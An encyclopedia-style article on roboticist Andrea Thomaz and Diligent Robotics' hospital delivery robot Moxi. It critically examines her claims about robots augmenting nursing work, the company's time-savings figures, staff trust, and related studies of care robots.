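# Andrea Thomaz on robots that assist workers and on realistic expectations of robots

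## Andrea Thomaz, her company and its hospital robot

Andrea Thomaz is a roboticist from Texas who works on human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots understand, work with and affect one another. She co-founded Diligent Robotics, an Austin company whose wheeled, one-armed robot, Moxi, carries medications, lab samples and supplies around hospitals. In interviews and talks since 2018, she has made three main claims. The first is that robots should take over chores from clinical staff without replacing them. The second is that people who share a corridor with a robot must be able to tell what it is about to do, and to trust it. The third is that turning a working demonstration into a product that works for customers every day takes much more work.

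### From the Media Lab to a company

After a first degree in electrical engineering at the University of Texas at Austin, Thomaz applied to the MIT Media Lab in 1999. She told Epstein (2019), in *Will the future of work be ethical?*, that she thought at the time that smarter computers would be easier to use. In her second year, the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal joined the lab and became her adviser, and Thomaz turned to social robots, which she describes as useful robots that people want to be around. ScienceWriters' short biography, *Andrea Thomaz*, dates her master's degree to 2002 and her doctorate to 2006. She then spent nine years at Georgia Tech and returned to the University of Texas at Austin in January 2016.

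At both universities she directed a group called the Socially Intelligent Machines Lab. Thomaz wanted to model in software how people learn from one another, so that an ordinary person could teach a robot a new task without programming it. According to *Diligent Robotics*, by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the agency funded her experiments on humanoid social robots in 2008 and, in 2010, her research on what she called socially guided machine learning.

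Neither Thomaz nor her co-founder, Vivian Chu, who had been her doctoral student at Georgia Tech, came from healthcare. They looked for a workplace where a robot could join a team of people. In an April 2022 interview, Olsen's *'A little bit sci-fi'*, Thomaz said they chose hospitals because hospitals were short of workers and many different employees lost time to small errands that a machine could run. A hospital ward is also what roboticists call a semi-structured environment. The walls and stockrooms stay in place while people, beds and equipment move, which makes a ward harder for a robot to work in than a factory cell but easier than a shopping mall.

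Accounts differ on when the company began. Fortune (2022) and VentureBeat's *Moxi is a hospital robot with social intelligence* give 2016. Diligent Robotics gives 2017 in its press releases, and Thomaz told Epstein that she and Chu, who was then graduating, got together at the end of 2017. The grant history probably explains the difference. Thomaz entered the National Science Foundation's commercialization program in 2015, and the venture, formerly called Diligent Droids, won small-business grants of $225,000 in 2016 and $500,000 in 2017. So some form of the firm existed in 2016, and it seems to have become a full-time company about a year later. It raised its first $2.1 million from investors in January 2018.

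The founders' first hospital robot was Poli, a one-armed prototype that they tried out in three Austin hospitals. WNCG's *Diligent Robotics Brings Socially Intelligent Robots to Healthcare Teams* (2018), from Thomaz's research group at the University of Texas, describes Poli using a stored floor map to find a supply closet and putting together kits for delivery. Moxi replaced Poli later in 2018. The company wanted a name that was neither human nor gendered, and Thomaz has said that a program produced about fifty two-syllable candidates ending in "i" or "e".

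### What Moxi is and what it does

Moxi is a mobile manipulator, a robot that can move through a building and handle objects with an arm. The company built the 2018 version largely from other firms' parts. Ackerman's *Moxi Prototype from Diligent Robotics Starts Helping Out in Hospitals* lists a wheeled base from Fetch Robotics, a lightweight Kinova arm and a Robotiq gripper. The robot sensed its surroundings with a laser scanner and a depth camera. Its torso stood on a telescoping pillar, so the arm could reach both a high shelf and the floor while the base stayed narrow. Thomaz called the size of the base the biggest constraint in a hospital.

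The robot is about four and a half feet tall, because the designers did not want it to be taller than the people around it. Its head moves and has simple illuminated eyes, and staff interact with it mostly through a tablet on its front. It uses the hospital's Wi-Fi and switches to mobile data when the Wi-Fi fails, as the company found it often did.

The robot's storage changed most after contact with customers. Early versions had open containers that anyone could put things in or take things from. In *Interview with Andrea Thomaz (co-founder of Diligent Robotics)* (Roberts, 2022), Thomaz said that hospitals wanted to know who had removed an item, which limited what the robot could carry. Diligent therefore added locking containers and a badge reader, and a container now opens only for someone with permission.

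Moxi has locked storage, so it can bring medications up from the pharmacy and take lab samples down to the central laboratory. It also fetches light equipment from central supply and meals from the kitchen. Diligent calls this point-to-point delivery, meaning that the robot carries an item from one place in the building to another on request. Hospitals already move most of their goods on scheduled rounds. Moxi handles errands that fall between rounds, such as fetching the wound dressing kit that a nurse needs before a patient can go home. Diligent first wrote separate software for laboratory and pharmacy runs, but later replaced both with a general system in which a hospital can mark any location as a stop. Staff call the robot from a kiosk or by text message, according to *Nurse's Mechanical Helper*, a profile of Moxi from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

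One such errand is delivering infusion medication to a cancer patient. The pharmacy mixes these drugs just before use, and the patient should get them as soon as possible afterward. Somebody usually carries them by hand, and Thomaz has described both pharmacy technicians and nurses interrupting other work to do it. In April 2022 she spoke of "a lot of interest" in automating this delivery, so the sequence below comes from her general account of how Moxi works, not from a record of a particular trip.

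A staff member requests Moxi to pick up medication from the pharmacy and deliver it to the nursing unit. Moxi drives to the pharmacy and plays a short phrase to announce the pickup. The technician holds a badge to the reader, puts the medication into the container and closes it. The software plans a route from a map of the hospital's walls, then checks sixty times a second for anything not on the map, such as a person walking by or a bed in the hallway. Moxi turns its head to the left before making a left turn. At a closed door, it stops, points its head at the wall button and presses the button with its arm. It rides the elevator and announces the floor where it will get off. On the unit, a nurse with the right badge opens the container, takes the drug to the patient and gives it without the robot's help.

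In that sequence, people load and unload the robot, and it uses its arm for doors and elevators. In 2018, though, Thomaz told Ackerman that Moxi needed no help at either end of a task because its arm could pick an item up and put it down. The company's early plans had the arm mainly picking supplies out of bins. By 2022, she was describing it to Olsen chiefly as a way for the robot to get through a building designed for people.

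### The Texas trials of 2018 and 2019

Much of that change goes back to trials that began in September 2018. In *How Diligent's Robots Are Making a Difference in Texas Hospitals* (IEEE Spectrum, 2020), Thomaz reported that Moxi had worked for more than 120 days in total at four Texas hospitals, one of them a children's hospital, alongside more than 125 nurses and clinicians.

Diligent used the trials mainly to find out what nurses wanted. Thomaz told Roberts that company employees, including engineers, spent six to eight weeks with each of four nursing units, rotating in and out a week or two at a time. They asked the nurses what a robot should do for them, but the nurses had few good ideas until they had seen one at work. The team mocked up and tried any suggestion that seemed at all reasonable.

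The fullest description of the trials is Tietze and McBride (2020), in *Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice*, a case study that the American Nurses Association produced in collaboration with Diligent. It covers three of the four sites, which took their turns over twelve months: Texas Health Presbyterian Hospital in Dallas, the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston and Houston Methodist Hospital. Each tried the robot on a single unit of 16 to 21 beds. The work differed from place to place:

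- In Dallas, Moxi delivered water bottles twice a day ahead of medication times, removed bags of soiled linen and took specimens to the laboratory in a lockbox.
- In Galveston it restocked the drawers outside patients' rooms. It also checked stock levels in the unit's supply room and collected what was missing from the materials department.
- In Houston it brought slippers and a bracelet to patients whose risk of falling had gone up, and checked that the sign outside each room matched the patient's record.

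The robot spent less time on each unit than the six to eight weeks Thomaz mentions. The Galveston trial ran from January 21 to February 15, 2019, and Houston's lasted four weeks. The total of 120 days across four hospitals also averages about a month each. The most likely explanation is that employees were on the unit for some weeks before or after the robot worked there.

None of the three hospitals connected Moxi to its electronic health records during the trial, so people had to do a lot of work to keep the robot supplied with instructions. In Dallas, the charge nurses, who run a unit during a shift, designed two forms listing what each patient would need, and Diligent's engineers used them to program the robot. The Houston hospital sent the company a report every thirty minutes with patients' names removed. Such a trial can show which errands nurses are glad to hand over, but it is weak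 evidence of how well the robot would work without engineers nearby.

The choice of sites also limits the evidence. The hospitals volunteered, and Tietze and McBride report that each had a reputation for innovation and was willing to test a robot. It also helped that they were close to the company's office in Austin. Only one of the three followed a formal research protocol, while the other two treated the trial as a quality improvement project. Tietze and McBride visited each site for six to eight hours and collected 119 comments from staff. The hospitals measured different things, so their results can't be combined into a single estimate of time saved.

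The main result for Diligent was a decision to build its product around longer trips. Thomaz told Roberts that fetching things from distant departments saved nurses far more time than tidying supplies within their own unit. The company dropped requests that came from only one hospital. Water delivery, for example, was popular at one site, but leaders at other hospitals considered it merely nice to have. Demaitre (2019) reported in *Diligent Robotics raises $3M in seed funding, launches Moxi hospital robot* that Diligent declared the trials finished in October 2019 and began to offer Moxi as a service, with a price based on how much each hospital uses it.

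### Where she has stated her views

Thomaz has set out her views mostly in interviews with journalists. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum first interviewed her by email for Ackerman (2018), *Diligent Robotics Bringing Autonomous Mobile Manipulation to Hospitals*, and again in 2020. The technology news site TechCrunch published Epstein's interview in 2019 and a second one, Heater (2021), *Robot response team*. The AI researcher Pieter Abbeel interviewed her in April 2021 for The Robot Brains Podcast episode *Andrea Thomaz on how Moxi the robot helped hospital nurses through Covid*. Roberts's interview for Robohub and Olsen's for MobiHealthNews both date from April 2022. In the printed interviews she discusses robots at work, not catastrophic risk from AI.

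The January 2018 article came out a few weeks after the company received its first investment, the 2020 article a few weeks after it raised $10 million, and both 2022 interviews around the time it announced a further $30 million. These pieces are good evidence of what Thomaz thinks, but they appeared when the company had news to promote.

Thomaz has also written two books and more than 50 research papers, according to her speaker biography in *The Robot Teammate* (Fred Hutch, 2026), a talk announcement from the Seattle cancer center. The nearest thing to a signed op-ed is *The Rise of the Female Founder and Robotics in the Human Environment* (Thomaz, 2018), a Q&A on the website of Next Coast Ventures, one of Diligent's investors. In it she says that investors and hospitals have to see "the sweet spot of what robots can and can't do", and she complains that people read science fiction into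 robots. There are also recordings of a research lecture, *Robots learning from human teachers* (Thomaz, 2015), and a TEDxPeachtree talk on social robots for a general audience, both from her Georgia Tech years.

Diligent Robotics' own publications are a separate category. Its press releases often quote Thomaz, and an essay on its website, *Learning from People, Integrating Robots Into Unstructured Environments*, argues much as she does that robots should enhance jobs, not replace them. The essay is unsigned, so it counts as the company's position.

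The most recent statement is the Fred Hutch announcement of an online talk on May 7, 2026. According to the abstract, the talk covers the routine tasks that robots can take from clinicians, how trust develops, and "what remains hard". She was discussing the same three subjects in 2018, so her position appears to have changed little since then.

Throughout that period, Thomaz was selling the robot she described. She ran Diligent from its founding until Serve Robotics acquired it in January 2026, and the Fred Hutch announcement still lists her as chairman and chief executive. Two hospital organizations that are customers, Cedars-Sinai and Shannon Healthcare, also invested in the 2022 round. Her first two claims, that the robot threatens nobody's job and that staff come to trust it, are what a hospital would want to hear before signing a contract. Her third claim warns customers that a feature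 they have seen working may not be ready for them. That is less convenient for a seller, so her word alone carries somewhat more weight there.

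## Robots should take over tasks, not whole jobs

Thomaz argues for augmentation, which means using a machine for part of a worker's tasks while the worker keeps the job. The alternative is replacement, where an employer uses the machine in order to employ or hire fewer people. Her argument has four steps:

1. Hospitals cannot find enough staff.
2. Nurses lose much of their working time to fetching and carrying.
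3. No robot can do a whole hospital job, but robots can do small parts of many jobs.
4. A hospital that hands those parts to a robot therefore gives its staff more time for patients.

She described the shortage to Heater in 2021 as "fewer people wanting to do the job" at a time when hospitals needed more of them. She said demand for care had been growing because the population was aging and the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, had given more Americans access to hospitals. The pandemic then made the shortage worse.

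Much of the argument depends on that shortage. A robot that runs errands doesn't take work from anyone when a hospital can't fill its vacancies, but if there were plenty of applicants, the hospital could use the same robot as a reason to hire fewer of them. Nurses' managers, not Diligent, decide whether nurses then spend more time with patients.

### The 30 percent figure

Thomaz usually says that nurses lose 30 percent of their time. In a video that Ackerman included in his January 2018 article, she said that they spend about that much of their time on "hunting and gathering", which means searching for supplies and bringing them to where they are needed. Ackerman cites no study for the number in the article.

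Later versions of the figure differ in what they count and whom they credit. New Equipment Digest's *Meet Moxi* (2019) gives an average of 30 percent for all clinical staff and credits Diligent. Later that year, Leung wrote in *Helping Hospitals*, a short item for Time magazine, that "studies show" nurses spend up to 30 percent of their shifts this way. Diligent Robotics' *Nurses* page also refers to studies without naming them. An American Nurses Association profile of a hospital executive who uses Moxi gives 33 percent. The page for a Johnson & Johnson podcast with Thomaz as a guest instead gives roughly 30 percent as the share of a shift that nurses devote to patient care, with everything else, including paperwork, taking up the rest.

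The 30 percent figure traces back to Diligent, not to research that anyone could check. Texas Monthly's *How Robots Are Revolutionizing Nursing* also credits the company, and adds that the number inspired the founders to build Moxi. The change from "average" to "up to" matters too, because if 30 percent is the maximum, the average could be much lower.

Nurses lose time to errands. Trish Fairbanks, chief nursing officer of the Illinois health system Endeavor Health, said she noticed this when she shadowed them. But how much time they lose is uncertain, and Moxi can recover only some of it. After the Texas trials, Diligent chose to focus on long trips between departments, so a nurse looking for a missing item in her own unit's supply room still has to find it herself.

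### What robots can't do and what nobody wants them to do

In April 2022 Thomaz gave two versions of the third step of her argument. She told Olsen that "today, with state-of-the-art robotics technology", one could not imagine a robot doing any hospital job in full. She told Roberts that there was no hospital job "that you would actually want to give over" to automation.

The statement to Olsen is about what robots can do "today," so it becomes weaker as robots improve. If it were the only reason for keeping people in their jobs, the promise that Moxi replaces nobody would hold only until robots could do those jobs.

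Thomaz's statement to Roberts is about what people want, so it could stay true however good robots become. She did not give a reason for it in that interview, but it is easy to find one for nurses. For their study of the Texas trials, Tietze and McBride interviewed Barbara Cherry, a nursing professor at Texas Tech who had worked on a project about robots in home care. The caregivers in her project said that their work changed every day with the patient's needs, and they doubted that a robot would know a patient well enough to notice those changes. Cherry's team concluded that robots could augment care but not replace it.

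Thomaz's claim that nobody would want to automate any one person's job is least convincing for a courier who carries specimens all day. She said "no one person's job", which includes couriers as well as nurses. The courier would object to losing the income, but a patient might not notice, and a finance director might be pleased.

Besides saving time, Thomaz sees safety as a reason for automation. In the first months of the pandemic she told Hayasaki, in *Moxi during COVID-19*, that people should automate dangerous activities wherever they can. "That's what robots are for," she said. She and Chu were then talking with hospitals about using robots for riskier tasks inside patients' rooms, not just errands.

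### A teammate that works alone

Thomaz often calls Moxi a teammate, by which she means a robot that does tasks on its own rather than one that stands beside a nurse and helps. In 2020 IEEE Spectrum asked her how soon a nurse might say, "Moxi, could you hold this for me?" She thought it would be "amazing" if every clinician one day had a robot available for that, but she doubted that serving as someone's "third hand" was the best use of a robot that could spend the night preparing for the next shift.

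Thomaz reasoned that robots are much worse than people at handling objects, so a robot will struggle to compete with a person who is already standing there. She thought it better to give the robot a different errand and let it do the whole errand. She looked for processes that run across several departments, where a nurse does one piece, a patient care technician another and a supply clerk a third, and asked which piece the robot Moxi could take. Ideally, the software would work out from the patient's electronic record that something was needed, and the robot would bring it without the nurse having to ask.

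One of the staff comments that Tietze and McBride collected makes the same point from the nurse's side. The speaker said they could do Moxi's work faster than Moxi, but preferred to leave it to the robot and do something more useful. A robot that is slower than a person can still help if it frees that person for more valuable work.

Thomaz wants a robot teammate to augment a job by automating its errands completely. This works well for a nurse, whose errands are scattered among many other duties. But for someone whose shift consists almost entirely of errands, handing them over one at a time would leave very little of the job.

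### How much time the robot saves

In February 2025, Diligent Robotics published its largest estimate of the work its robots had saved, in the press release *Not a Pilot, Not a Prototype*. The robots had completed one million deliveries, which the company said had saved clinical staff over 1.5 billion steps and over 575,000 hours. That comes to about 1,500 steps and 34.5 minutes per delivery.

Those two averages do not match well. A person walks 1,500 steps in about 15 minutes. The release also gives Moxi's average task time as 20 to 26 minutes, so Diligent credits staff with saving more time than the robot spent on the errand. Some of the difference may be real. A nurse who walks to the pharmacy may have to wait for an elevator and the medication, and may need a few minutes to resume interrupted work. But Diligent does not explain in the release how it counted the hours. If it had counted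 only walking time, the total would be about 250,000 hours, less than half the published figure. A full account would subtract the time that staff spend calling, loading and emptying the robot, and the labor of the people who assist it remotely.

The numbers from Children's Hospital Los Angeles are stranger. BioscienceLA's *Health Care Robots* reports that Moxi traveled more than 35 miles in its first two months there and saved staff 426 hours, but a person can walk 35 miles in about 12 hours. If each errand took 20 to 26 minutes, as in Diligent's later average, 426 hours would cover about 1,000 to 1,300 errands of less than 200 feet each. Yet the hospital wanted the robot because pharmacy technicians were walking medications across its campus. Perhaps the distance covers only one of its two robots, or the hours include something besides the trips staff no longer had to make. Either way,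 the 426 hours should not count as a measurement of time saved.

The estimates from the Texas trials are much lower. At Houston Methodist, where Moxi completed over 1,150 tasks in a month, Diligent reported to the hospital that this may have saved nurses and patient care assistants about 3.5 hours a day. That is about five minutes saved per task, at about 40 tasks a day. Many of the tasks were short runs to the unit's own supply room, which would probably save less time than a trip to the pharmacy. Still, the saving per task is about a seventh of what Diligent later claimed for its whole fleet. The Dallas hospital estimated from observation that Moxi saved about five minutes per nurse per patient.

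If nurses lose 30 percent of their time, as claimed, one nurse loses 3.6 hours in a twelve-hour shift. By Diligent's own numbers, the robot in Houston saved the entire staff of a 20-bed unit about that much time in a day. That is useful, but far from enough to solve the problem Thomaz describes, so her decision to switch to longer trips makes sense.

None of these figures measures whether staff spend more time at the bedside, which is the benefit claimed for the robots. Cedars-Sinai tracked how long Moxi took to finish a task, which was under 30 minutes. Its chief nursing executive, David Marshall, said in Axios' *Austin robotics firm set to ramp up production on nurse helpers* (2022) that staff members had told him they had more time for direct patient care. He is not an independent source, since Cedars-Sinai invested in Diligent, and Tietze and McBride thank him among the Galveston staff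 who took part in the 2019 trial.

Tietze and McBride asked each trial hospital how the time nurses spent with patients had changed, but received descriptions rather than measurements. Most nurses said they used the extra time to teach patients and prepare them for discharge. That is encouraging, but Tietze and McBride call their project a case study review, not a research study. To test properly whether the robot gives nurses more time with patients, an independent observer would have to time nurses on comparable units with and without it.

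### Where the saved time goes

Thomaz told Ackerman that when Diligent tested its first prototype in three Austin hospitals, the staff at each one began by asking whether the robot was going to take their jobs. Once her team explained that it would only play a supporting role, the staff wanted to know when they would get one. But one staff member recalled that during the later Texas trials, people on the unit still had to keep reminding themselves and others that Moxi was not replacing anyone. By 2025 Thomaz was describing concerns about jobs as something from the early days. She may well be right, but her account is evidence of how staff feel, and hospitals decide how many people to employ on other grounds.

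The Texas Nurses Association also told Axios that it saw a "great opportunity" for technology to take on some of this work. The group is a professional association, not a union that bargains over staffing, so its optimism is weak evidence of how a union would respond if a hospital proposed counting robots when setting staffing levels.

Richard Booth, a nursing researcher at the University of Western Ontario, gave Tietze and McBride the most specific warning. He thinks nurses should prepare to give some tasks to robots, but he worries that hospitals may use the saved time to assign each nurse more patients, or to cut the number of nurses or their hours on a unit. Patients would then see no more of their nurses than before, even if the robot did everything Thomaz says it does. Booth wants policies that protect the saved time, and Tietze and McBride agree.

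Hospitals' own cost comparisons show why this worry is reasonable. Omkar Kulkarni, the chief innovation officer at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, told BioscienceLA that leasing two robots cost less per hour than full-time employees doing the same work. According to the article, the hospital was seeing an immediate return on its money. Elmhurst Hospital, near Chicago, would not disclose the price of its robot, but called it "cheaper than hiring human help for the same amount of time" in Medical Xpress' *Jetsons-style robots invading Chicago-area hospitals* (2022).

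If all the technicians keep the same hours, the lease adds an expense without lowering the wage bill, though it may be worth paying because skilled people can do more skilled work. The hospital saves money on labor only if it pays for fewer hours than it otherwise would have, most likely by not hiring someone. That would count as replacement even without layoffs. Neither hospital reported cutting jobs, and Kulkarni said his aim was to let staff work "at the top of their skillset". He also expects qualified clinical staff to remain scarce. If he is right, the hospital might not have been able to fill the job anyway.

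Whether taking over tasks leads to job cuts depends on whose time the robot saves. Robinson (2024), a nurse who drew on a Diligent case study, reported that Moxi had saved almost 9,500 hours in ten months at Elmhurst and its sister hospital. If that figure is right, it equals the working time of five or six full-time employees. Managers would find it hard to cut jobs if those hours were spread across hundreds of nurses, ten or twenty minutes at a time, but they could leave several posts unfilled if most of the hours came from one delivery team.

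Pharmacy technicians are probably closer to nurses in this respect. They prepare medications as well as carry them, and the Los Angeles hospital bought the robot's service so that the technicians could do their other work. Couriers and supply staff are more exposed to replacement. In Houston, the director of supply chain management already wanted to reduce the time his department took to deliver one-off requests, and Moxi tried making those deliveries on five days of the trial. This was the supply department's own work, not a chore that had fallen to a nurse.

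Booth pointed out that hospitals have for years moved tasks from nurses to patient care assistants, who work under nurses' supervision. Robots may now take tasks from the assistants. Bonnie Clipper, a nurse and innovation consultant, wrote an enthusiastic foreword to Tietze and McBride's study, but she too called for more research on support roles and expected people in those roles to need retraining.

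### Robots and employment in Japanese nursing homes

The best independent evidence on robots and care jobs comes from Japan. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) covers 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About a quarter had at least one robot. Most of the robots were monitoring systems that alert staff when a resident falls or gets out of bed. Others helped staff lift residents or helped residents move around.

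Nursing homes that buy robots may differ from other homes in ways that also affect staffing. To deal with this, the researchers used differences in government subsidies as what economists call an instrumental variable. Some of Japan's prefectures planned to subsidize many robots per nursing home and others few or none, apparently for reasons unrelated to local staffing. If the subsidies affected staffing only by leading homes to adopt robots, then the staffing differences associated with the subsidies show how the robots affected staffing.

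By this method, adopting robots increased the number of care workers by 28 percent, the number of nurses by 39 percent and total employment by about 26 percent. Managers in homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff. All the growth was among non-regular employees, who have flexible contracts with fewer benefits and often work part-time. The number of regular employees did not change significantly.

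The estimates are surprisingly large. A simple comparison that doesn't use the subsidies gives only 3 to 8 percent more staff in homes with robots, and the typical subsidy was capped at about $1,000 per robot. The survey recorded how many people worked in each home but not their hours. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that homes may have replaced full-time workers with a larger number of part-time ones, which would leave total labor unchanged. This is more plausible because they found no significant change in revenue growth, and a home with flat revenue would struggle to pay for a quarter more labor. An earlier version of the paper, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka's *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, also found that robots reduced the monthly wages of regular nurses. Nurses might disagree with the researchers, who took this as a sign that the work had become less of a burden.

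Three of the same researchers later ran their own surveys in 2020 and 2022. Their summary for the Cato Institute reports much smaller effects. Homes with 10 percent more robots had about 0.24 percent more employees, and doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with about 1.2 more caregivers or nurses per home. Residents had fewer bed sores, and staff restrained them less often, but homes with mobility robots had more falls. The study shows only correlations. The paper itself, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, reports that care workers shifted their effort toward "human touch" tasks as robots took over other work, which is close to what Thomaz predicts for nurses.

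Together, the Japanese studies make it unlikely that robots of this kind lead to large cuts in care staff, at least where workers are as scarce as they are in Japan. They support Thomaz's claim more strongly for nurses than for other workers. The robots lifted and monitored residents but did not deliver supplies, and the main results cover care workers, nurses and total employment. A nursing home could have cut the jobs of people who carry laundry or meals even as its total staff grew.

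## How a robot earns the trust of staff and patients

Thomaz told IEEE Spectrum in 2020 that a workplace robot must do a job well and also be "something that people want to have around". Nurses, patients and visitors share corridors and elevators with Moxi. Many visitors have never seen a robot, and some are worried about a sick relative. Thomaz did not want Moxi to add to their stress.

### Showing people what the robot will do next

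Moxi moves its head before it turns or presses a button, so people nearby can see what it is about to do and step aside in time. Roboticists call this kind of movement legible.

Thomaz gave Moxi eyes because people look for a robot's focus of attention. If a robot has no eyes, she said, people decide that the camera is its eyes. She thought it better to choose the signal than to leave people to guess. Two robots from her university years, Simon and Curie, had realistic eyes, but every eyeball and eyelid needed a motor that would have to work all day in a hospital, so Moxi has simple lights instead.

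Tietze and McBride noted that the robot's eyes also led some patients in the Texas trials to suspect that the eyes were recording them. The eyes are only lights, but Moxi does carry cameras, so the patients had reason to wonder.

### Limiting what people expect

Thomaz told Olsen that Moxi mostly beeps because she does not want to "over-communicate its intelligence". People are used to voice assistants such as Alexa, so they tend to answer a robot that speaks fluently, and Moxi could not have understood them. Before she started the company, her lab spent years studying how robots might hold a real conversation. She told Roberts that she learned from this how hard the problem is and how much people want it solved.

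Conversation software has improved greatly since Thomaz gave these reasons, so fluent speech would now be easier to add. But fluent speech would still mislead people if they asked the robot for help it could not give.

A German research team made the opposite choice. In *Nurses' Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, Friese, Klebbe and Heimann-Steinert (2026) tested a robot that takes spoken commands, talks, and shows animated eyes and a mouth on a screen. Earlier studies in the project had found that caregivers preferred to use speech, and that a human-like appearance can make people accept a robot more readily and think it more competent. The robot is five feet nine inches tall, well over a foot taller than Moxi, yet the nurses who tried it rated it highly.

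So a robot doesn't have to be short and nearly silent for nurses to accept it. But Thomaz limits Moxi's speech mainly to stop people from overestimating what the robot can do, and the German test could not measure that. The participants followed written instructions for each exchange with the robot, so they had little chance to ask for something it couldn't do.

Thomaz told VentureBeat that people form an "immediate connection" with something that has a face and eyes, and that she wanted Moxi to be a trusted member of the team. Moxi's face encourages people to treat it as a colleague, while its beeps remind them that it understands very little. Thomaz described this to Roberts as a balance, but she has not published a test of whether Moxi's design achieves it.

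### Introducing the robot to staff

When Moxi arrives at a hospital, nursing leaders usually take it around the units. They explain that they value the nurses' time and brought in the robot to save them from running errands, which also addresses the fear that it will take their jobs. Once Diligent has mapped the building, staff spend about two weeks on practice deliveries, in which Moxi brings them water or candy or carries notes between them. A mistake with candy harms nobody, so staff can learn how the robot behaves before they rely on it for medication.

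Thomaz told Olsen that she had been "pleasantly surprised" by how readily people accepted the robot. UT Southwestern, a Dallas medical center that uses Moxi, trained nurses in every unit beforehand and describes their response as very positive. Both the company and its customer have reasons to present the introduction as a success, and nurses may hesitate to criticize a robot that their managers have just shown them.

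### Safety, accountability and liking

A nurse who says she trusts Moxi could mean that it won't run into her, that nobody can tamper with what it carries, or simply that she likes it, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

**Physical safety.** Moxi's sixty checks a second are frequent enough, since a person walking at a normal pace moves less than an inch between them. But we can't tell from the rate whether the software recognizes what the sensors pick up, or how quickly the robot can stop. Both matter because Moxi weighs 300 pounds, according to the American Hospital Association's *Collaborative Robot Aims to Ease Stress on Nurses*.

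UTMB (2023), the Texas hospital system that hosted one of the early trials, says Moxi "won't bump into people or objects in hallways". This is a customer's description, not a test result. In the trials, staff commenting on space mentioned the need to avoid bumping into Moxi. One person said the day shift was so hectic that the robot lacked room to maneuver, and that staff had to wait until 11 a.m. for it to do anything.

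The first version of Moxi gave up speed for safety. When Diligent began delivering a new version in August 2026, Thomaz said the first one "often had to move conservatively" to operate safely in crowded hallways. The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026) gives the company's figure that the new robot interprets its surroundings 10 to 15 times faster. The article gives no collision rate for either version. To show that the new robot is faster without being less safe, Diligent would need to publish how many times per hour of driving each version touches a person.

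In the Texas trials, before Moxi had locked drawers and a badge reader, staff could not put needles or medications in its bins. Thomaz told the chip maker NVIDIA that clinical staff need to know who put an item in and who took it out, and that the container stayed locked the whole way.

This is the best-supported of the three kinds of trust, because it depends on a lock and a record rather than anyone's impression of the robot. But the record can't show that a technician loaded the right drug or settle who is responsible for a mistake. Richard Booth, a Canadian nursing researcher, told Tietze and McBride that nurses need to consider whom to blame when a robot's error harms a patient. It could be the nurse working with the robot, the engineer who programmed it or the manufacturer.

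Patients and visitors liked Moxi. Within two weeks of the first trial, they were approaching it far more than Diligent had planned for, since the company had expected the robot to deal mainly with nurses and doctors. Thomaz described whole families who came on the weekend to visit a grandmother and see the robot on her unit. One child wrote to the company to ask where Moxi lived, according to the technology site My TechDecisions.

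The team responded by making Moxi more sociable. Between tasks, it took an extra lap of the unit so that people could take selfies with it, and the engineers programmed it to recognize greetings such as "hi Moxi".

This popularity slowed the robot down. In one Houston skyway, people taking selfies consistently held it up for 10 to 15 minutes, while a hallway two floors below was always empty. One such delay would add roughly 50% to the average task time that Diligent later reported. Thomaz suggested routing the robot around crowds, for example by avoiding the cafeteria at noon. She also said the company still had to work out how Moxi could politely end an encounter.

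None of this is evidence that the robot is safe. People who like a robot may stand closer to it and watch it less carefully, so a popular robot needs good collision avoidance even more than an unpopular one.

### Studies of other hospital robots

In *Evaluating Social Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing Care* (2025), Leoste, Lubi and colleagues tried a small wheeled robot called temi at a nursing care clinic in Tallinn, Estonia. For two weeks in the summer of 2024, it guided visitors, delivered light items and patrolled the corridors at night. The researchers invited all 45 employees to take part. Twenty filled in a questionnaire after a short training session, and five filled in the same questionnaire at the end.

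| Staff who… | Before the trial | After the trial |
|---|---|---|
| thought robots were safe | 13 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
| found robots trustworthy | 11 of 20 | 3 of 5 |
| were ready to use robots in daily work | 14 of 20 | 4 of 5 |
| thought robots could make their work easier | 12 of 20 | 1 of 5 |

Leoste and colleagues conclude that working with a robot for a short time can increase confidence in it, but their sample is too small to show this. Three-quarters of the people who answered the first survey did not answer the second, and people who disliked the robot may have been less willing to attend the closing seminar, where most of the forms were available.

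The last row is the most interesting because it contrasts with the others. The remaining five all found the robot safe and pleasant, but only one thought it could make the work easier. This could be chance. If 60 percent of the staff still thought the robot was useful, a random five would include at most one of them about 9 percent of the time. Still, it is a good example of Thomaz's point that a robot can be socially acceptable without being useful.

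Staff in Tallinn did not share Thomaz's view of the robot as a teammate. Before the trial, 19 of the 20 called robots tools and one called them colleagues. Afterward, all five called them tools. They were willing to use the robot anyway, so hospitals may not need to persuade nurses that a robot is a teammate.

The German test of the talking robot had a larger sample and a more controlled setting. Thirty people, most of them working in nursing, came in pairs to a Berlin laboratory set up as a small ward. They took turns as nurse and patient while the robot passed on messages and delivered items and drinks. Each session took about 90 minutes.

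Their median usability score was 20 out of 21. Their median score for intention to use the robot was 224.5 on a scale from 0 to 300, though individual answers covered the whole scale. People who found the robot more useful also tended to be more interested in using it, with a correlation of 0.74. That supports Thomaz's emphasis on usefulness, but a correlation among thirty people cannot prove that finding the robot useful made them want to use it.

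The participants had volunteered to test a robot, which probably made them more favorable toward it than the average nurse. Friese and colleagues had also helped design the tasks they were evaluating. Nobody in the laboratory had a full load of patients or had to wait for a late delivery. The study is good evidence that nurses can like a service robot after an hour and a half, but not that they will still want it after a year.

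In *Robots in Organizations* (2008), Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi studied one hospital where staff used an autonomous delivery robot. Staff on the postpartum unit fitted the robot into their work and viewed it fairly favorably. Staff on the medical units, who had less tolerance for interruptions, were much more negative. A hospital should therefore not assume from a successful trial on one unit that other units will welcome the robot.

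### How staff reacted to Moxi itself

In the Texas case study, on which Diligent collaborated, Tietze and McBride sorted the 119 staff comments into 33 categories and labeled 15 positive, 16 neutral or negative and two mixed. Their published percentages are shares of those categories, not of the staff, so they can't show how many people approved of the robot. The labels are also rough, with "We missed Moxi" in the neutral or negative group. The Galveston hospital gave staff a standard usability questionnaire adapted for robots, but the case study's summary of that site includes no scores.

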